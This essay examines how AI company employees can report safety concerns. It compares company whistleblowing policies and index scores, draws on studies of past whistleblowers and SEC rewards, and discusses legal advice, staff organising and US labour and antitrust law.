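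An Anthropic employee with a concern first has to work out which policy covers it. The company's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An unpublished policy covers violations of the law and of other company rules. An employee who is unsure which applies may give up. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are not certain enough to accuse anyone.

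A good reporting system lets investigators exchange messages with an anonymous employee, so they can ask her questions without learning her name. According to AIWI, Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. But software can't protect her identity if only three people saw the failed runs she is reporting.

The person who receives a report should not work for the person it accuses. In 2026 Meta was developing a procedure that would send every report about severe AI dangers to its internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. These people could act quickly, but the chief AI officer would receive even reports accusing that officer of hiding a danger. The investigator also needs access to the test logs and enough technical knowledge to read them. Without these, the investigator may accept a manager's explanation that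 missing test runs were faulty.

Deadlines matter because a warning about a model loses much of its value once the model is released. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to send updates within 30. But an update can contain no useful information, and an investigation may take three months when the launch is two weeks away. The company would then need to postpone the launch, or at least tell whoever approves it that a complaint is open.

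After the investigation, the investigator should tell the engineer what he found and what the company did about it. If she thinks he got it wrong, she should be able to appeal to the board or to another body independent of her managers. Someone should then check her pay, projects and performance reviews for at least a year, because subtle retaliation can begin after the investigator has closed the case, when her manager decides who will work on the next model.

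### How the companies' policies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Most of the criteria come from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive, and the rest are specific to AI. These are the scores for the steps in the engineer's case:

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
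|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy is easy to find | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Anonymous two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial recipient | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent, expert investigators | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
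| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average over all 29 criteria** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar averages but different weaknesses. On these scores, the engineer could stay anonymous most easily at Anthropic, would hear back soonest at OpenAI, and would have the best chance of an impartial recipient at Google. She could not count on any of the three to check later whether her manager had punished her. The 29 criteria do not cover whether a company can hold back a release while it investigates, so a company could get a perfect score without being able to do so.

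A company can score zero for a safeguard it has if the institute found no information about it. California already requires large developers to send monthly updates to covered employees who use their anonymous channels, so Anthropic and Meta may well send them despite scoring zero for feedback. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and some policies may have changed since.

The scores also rest on different kinds of evidence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a dedicated policy. The institute scored Google and Meta largely on their answers to its questionnaire, and xAI on answers from 2025. Companies can overstate their protections in such answers. Asked whether it protects staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, when internal channels fail, OpenAI chose the answer for full protection. It then added that its policy specifically protects disclosures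 to agencies that enforce the law. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media.

The policies have improved since July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave its highest score, 3.56, to OpenAI and 2.44 to Anthropic. A policy that followed the international standard ISO 37002 would have scored 8.35. Anthropic has since published its policy, which is a real improvement. But Meta's rise from 2.2 in November 2025 to 4.7 in 2026 may largely reflect what paperwork it submitted, because the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which records the answers to the earlier questionnaire, has columns for five companies but none for Meta.

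Scores for single criteria can also change implausibly. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 each for anonymous two-way contact in its November 2025 edition, and 0 each half a year later. Three companies are unlikely to have abolished the same safeguard within months, especially as OpenAI and Meta still had hotlines run by an outside provider. More likely, the institute applied the criterion more strictly. The gap between xAI and the others is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4 is not.

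### Why a written policy is weak evidence

Meta scored 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation its policy prohibits, but in practice it has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a critical memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The case is not about AI safety, and Meta says it is only holding her to a contract she signed. But a Meta researcher deciding whether to report a danger will probably have heard of the case, even if they have never read the policy.

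The companies' safety frameworks have the same limitation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, which includes whether staff can speak up, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. xAI scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although its whistleblowing policy scored far below Google's. The two assessments covered different documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does.

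Their results do suggest why a report might achieve little even if it reaches the right office. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk. An investigator could confirm everything the engineer said and still find that nobody outside her manager's chain of command had the job of acting on it.

Records of how companies have treated past reports would be better evidence. The Future of Life Institute says that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, but it gave all nine AI companies it assessed a score of zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which compares six developers, found none that publishes the outcomes of reports.

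The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own. If OpenAI received 10 reports one year and 40 the next, its safety might have got worse or its staff might have begun to trust the reporting system. The share of reporters who gave their names would help to distinguish these explanations, because people who expect punishment tend to report anonymously. It would also help to know how many reports the investigators confirmed and how many reporters still worked at the company two years later. Companies of this size could usually publish these totals without identifying anyone. The institute's test of a healthy culture is whether at least 70 per cent of staff agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

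### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

The best collection of cases on what whistleblowers go through comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. About three-quarters took place in the United States.

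The whistleblowers were typically well educated and in their forties, and more often men than women. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they exposed, and roughly 80 per cent of those were mid-level employees or executives. Most first spoke up within a year of discovering the problem.

Many of the results are ranges because the sources are incomplete. The low figure counts only the cases where something clearly happened, and the high figure adds every case where it is unknown whether it happened.

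| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---:|
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Held a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their jobs unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Gained in their careers | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report to an outsider | 50% |
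| Made their last report to an outsider | at least 83% |

The last two rows imply that many internal channels failed. Of the 30 whistleblowers, fifteen first reported internally and at least 25 eventually reported to an outsider, so at least ten must have done both. AIWI's campaign for published policies, *Call on AI companies*, argues that employees naturally try internal channels first. Half of these whistleblowers didn't, though people who go straight to a newspaper are also more likely to appear on a list of famous cases.

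That selection affects nearly every figure, because the sample contains only people who spoke up and were eventually heard. It probably understates most how often whistleblowers stay anonymous, since people whose names are unknown rarely become famous. It may overstate retaliation, because a sacking attracts more attention than an internal investigation. But it also leaves out employees whose companies punished them and suppressed their reports, which could understate retaliation. The 57 to 67 per cent therefore can't be used as the chance that an OpenAI engineer would face retaliation.

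The finding about moral motives is fairly credible, even though whistleblowers have every reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered what the person stood to gain. They also cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they could have earned large rewards. But moral motives were often mixed with others, and the 30 cases cannot show how many equally principled colleagues kept quiet because they could not afford to speak.

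Fear of retaliation initially deterred at least 43 per cent of the whistleblowers from speaking. At least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act, and at least 47 per cent feared losing friends or standing. A ban on retaliation addresses only the first of these concerns.

### Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine

Rewards are the most direct way to offset what a whistleblower might lose. When a person's information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty. On a $50 million penalty, that would be $5 million to $15 million. Beri and Baker write that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. But few people who send a tip are ever paid. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints and paid awards to 47 people. That is about one person paid for every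 530 tips, but it is only a rough guide to the odds because the awards mostly concern tips from earlier years.

Some of the best evidence that rewards encourage people to report fraud is in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which examined frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care fraud often cheats the government, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose such fraud share in the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but experiments that Beri and Baker cite also found that people report more when they can earn money by it.

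Critics worry that rewards attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that a false tip does little harm unless it succeeds. If innocent companies were often fined, they would have less reason to obey the law. The quality of the office that sorts the tips is therefore very important, and the SEC's is reportedly understaffed, with only 30 to 50 people. Another worry is that payment might weaken people's moral motives for reporting, but experiments on this have had conflicting results. The low share of financial motives in the 30 cases is weak evidence either way, because only four of the whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them.

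For AI safety, the larger problem is that a reward set as a share of a fine depends on there being a fine. A researcher who thinks a planned model will be too hard to monitor, but knows of no law against it, could not earn a reward under a scheme like the SEC's. An AI employee could earn an SEC reward today only if the danger were also a securities matter.

Even where a law applies, the fines may be too small to fund a reward that would persuade someone to speak. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. California does not pay rewards from these fines, but if it paid 30 per cent, a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 per violation. For the employee with large unvested equity in the earlier example, the expected cost of speaking was $250,000 more than the expected benefit. If she thought her report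 had a 10 per cent chance of leading to the maximum fine, the reward would add only $30,000 to the expected benefit. At the same odds and a 20 per cent share, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million before she would speak.

Rewards based on fines also come only after a violation, and a bigger violation can bring a bigger reward, so a whistleblower has some reason to wait. But a warning about a dangerous model is most useful before anyone trains or releases it.

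A government could instead pay a fixed sum for information that leads a developer to fix a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Companies already make similar payments, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report faults. Meta's bounties cover some catastrophic risks, according to the *AI Safety Index*. Deciding which reports deserve the money would be difficult. A stolen password is easy to verify, but experts may disagree for years about whether a training method was dangerous. A company is also unlikely to pay for a report that its own executives ignored a warning, so the money would have to come from elsewhere.

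### Legal and practical help

A worried employee usually knows much less about whistleblowing than her company's lawyers do. Psst, a nonprofit, gives legal advice to concerned technology workers. In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander passed on a recommendation of Psst from people who help AI staff, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. An employee can contact Psst on Signal, preferably from a personal device without her employer's software on it. A lawyer replies and keeps the conversation confidential. Psst also helps people who are thinking of resigning, who may not have considered using the threat of resignation to bargain, and it can put them in touch with people who know how to deal with the press.

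Such advice can prevent mistakes an employee would not think of. Alexander writes that companies looking for a leaker check how often each person opened the leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to leak it tends to reread it. Another common mistake is to complain internally, get nowhere, and then send an anonymous report outside, because the company can easily guess who sent it.

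Reporting outside the company first protects an employee's anonymity, but under New York's law she is generally expected to try her employer first, and an internal complaint may later be her best proof that the company knew about the danger. If nobody knows that she reported anything, she will also find it hard to show that she was dismissed for it. Beri and Baker point out that being named can protect a whistleblower, because everyone can then see what happens to her. A lawyer can help her choose where to report before she sends the first email.

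An employee takes some risk even in talking to a lawyer if her evidence is a trade secret that reveals a danger but no violation of law. She would be wise to describe her problem in general terms and ask the lawyer what she may share before sending a model's design to anyone.

AIWI works more on the rules than on individual cases. It compares companies' policies, surveys their staff and drafts changes to legislation. In one of its proposals, Gitau and colleagues want the federal AI whistleblower bill to allow an official or court to order relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer has retaliated. As the bill stands, an employee would have to win her case first. The change would help her in the months after a report, when her savings may be running out.

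Neither Psst nor AIWI seems to have published how many AI employees it has advised or how their cases ended. Confidentiality explains the lack of detail, but they could still publish yearly totals. An employee has reason to ask who funds her adviser, since much of the money for AI safety nonprofits comes from people with shares in AI companies. Lawyers owe their duty to the client, not to donors, but the nonprofit decides which cases to take.

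### The case for organising staff

Staff can also act together, which reduces the risk to each of them. In the earlier example, the employee with large unvested equity put the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent and stayed silent. If she signed a complaint with 20 colleagues and thought this cut the chance to 3 per cent, her expected cost would fall from $450,000 to $170,000. That is less than her expected benefit of $200,000, so she would sign even if the joint complaint were no more persuasive than one from her alone.

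Alexander argues that safety-conscious staff who stay at AI companies should organise, but he doesn't think they need a formally recognised union. His main reason is that skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to leave. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is studying forms an organisation could take.

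A staff organisation could demand that a company keep its promises about outside evaluators, publish how much computing power goes to safety work, or take more care before dismissing people. Alexander thinks such an organisation would be useful even at a company whose leaders the staff trust. Executives find it hard to make credible promises when nobody inside the company can hold them to their word, and their promises are easier to believe if a staff organisation would publicly object to a broken one.

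The strongest evidence for his view of staff power is the November 2023 letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, which got Sam Altman back within days. But Altman's return also protected the value of the employees' shares. A strike to slow down a new model would cost the strikers money. It is unclear how many of the OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have stopped work for it.

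### What US labour law protects

The law supports Alexander's basic claim. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities", in which employees act together for their mutual aid or protection, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Two engineers who jointly ask OpenAI for clearer rules on talking to evaluators could therefore have some protection.

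Alexander leaves out an important exception. The Act does not cover supervisors, and it defines them by their duties rather than their titles. Someone who uses her own judgement to assign work to other employees, discipline them or direct them on the company's behalf will often count as one. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help to set company policy. Many of the researchers a company most needs to keep are team leaders. They would have the most power in a dispute, but the company might be free to dismiss them for joining it.

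Legal protection also depends on the purpose of the protest. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against nursing-home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline. The Board held that they had acted out of concern for the patients, not about their own working conditions. A researcher who protests because a model might harm the public could lose for the same reason. Alexander therefore suggests causes that are also workplace matters, such as whistleblower protection, the size of the safety team, and the prospect that AI will automate researchers' own jobs. The last would let researchers raise their fear of self-improving AI as a complaint about redundancy.

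Alexander gives the example of researchers refusing to work on a "looped transformer", a model design that is harder to monitor. This would be legally riskier than he suggests. The Board has generally held that employees lose their protection if they refuse part of the job while staying at work and drawing their pay. Stopping work altogether would be safer, but only if the dispute concerned their working conditions. The company could hire permanent replacements during such a strike. Alexander says it could then fire the strikers, but strikers who offer to return normally keep a right to suitable vacancies as these come up.

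An informal group, even one that calls itself the "OpenAI Safety Union", also lacks some of the rights that would have mattered most to the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Alexander thinks the accusations against them now appear false, though the public evidence can't establish that. He also thinks a union might have made OpenAI more careful, and a recognised union might well have. Its members can ask for a representative at an interview that could lead to discipline, such as the ones in which OpenAI inspected the researchers' phones. The Board decided in 2004 that employees without a union do not have this right. Most union contracts also require the employer to show a good reason for a dismissal, often to an independent arbitrator, who could have examined the evidence that OpenAI has kept private.

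Alexander replies that researchers are protected more by their bargaining power than by the law. Those worth tens of millions of dollars are hard to replace, and dismissing dozens of them would be a public relations disaster. This is plausible for famous researchers acting in large numbers, but much less reassuring for a junior policy analyst on a work visa, who would be relying on better-protected colleagues to walk out for her.

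### Agreements between staff at different companies

Alexander also proposes that staff at competing companies coordinate. If OpenAI's executives said they had to build the less monitorable model before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would also refuse to build it. If both groups refused, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. Executives who made the same agreement would risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, but Alexander says that negotiations between unions get less scrutiny.

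Alexander is right about ordinary union business, because American antitrust law largely exempts unions that act on their own to protect their members' interests as workers. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a union loses this exemption when it joins with employers to suppress competition. If Altman encouraged OpenAI's staff to get a promise from Anthropic's staff, a court might see a deal between the two companies, arranged through their employees. An agreement about which models to build is also further from normal union business than an agreement about pay. Alexander concedes that his example may be on the border of legality. Employees named in a lawsuit might not want a borderline case, but he would welcome one because the publicity would help and the courts might take longer to decide it than AI takes to match human abilities.

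Trade secrets are another obstacle, because an OpenAI engineer who explained an unreleased design to someone at Anthropic would be giving a secret to a competitor. Staff at each company could avoid much of the legal risk by separately and publicly stating a general limit, such as that they will not work on any model whose reasoning people cannot monitor. A general limit would leave more loopholes than a technical agreement, and employers could still dismiss staff for keeping to it.
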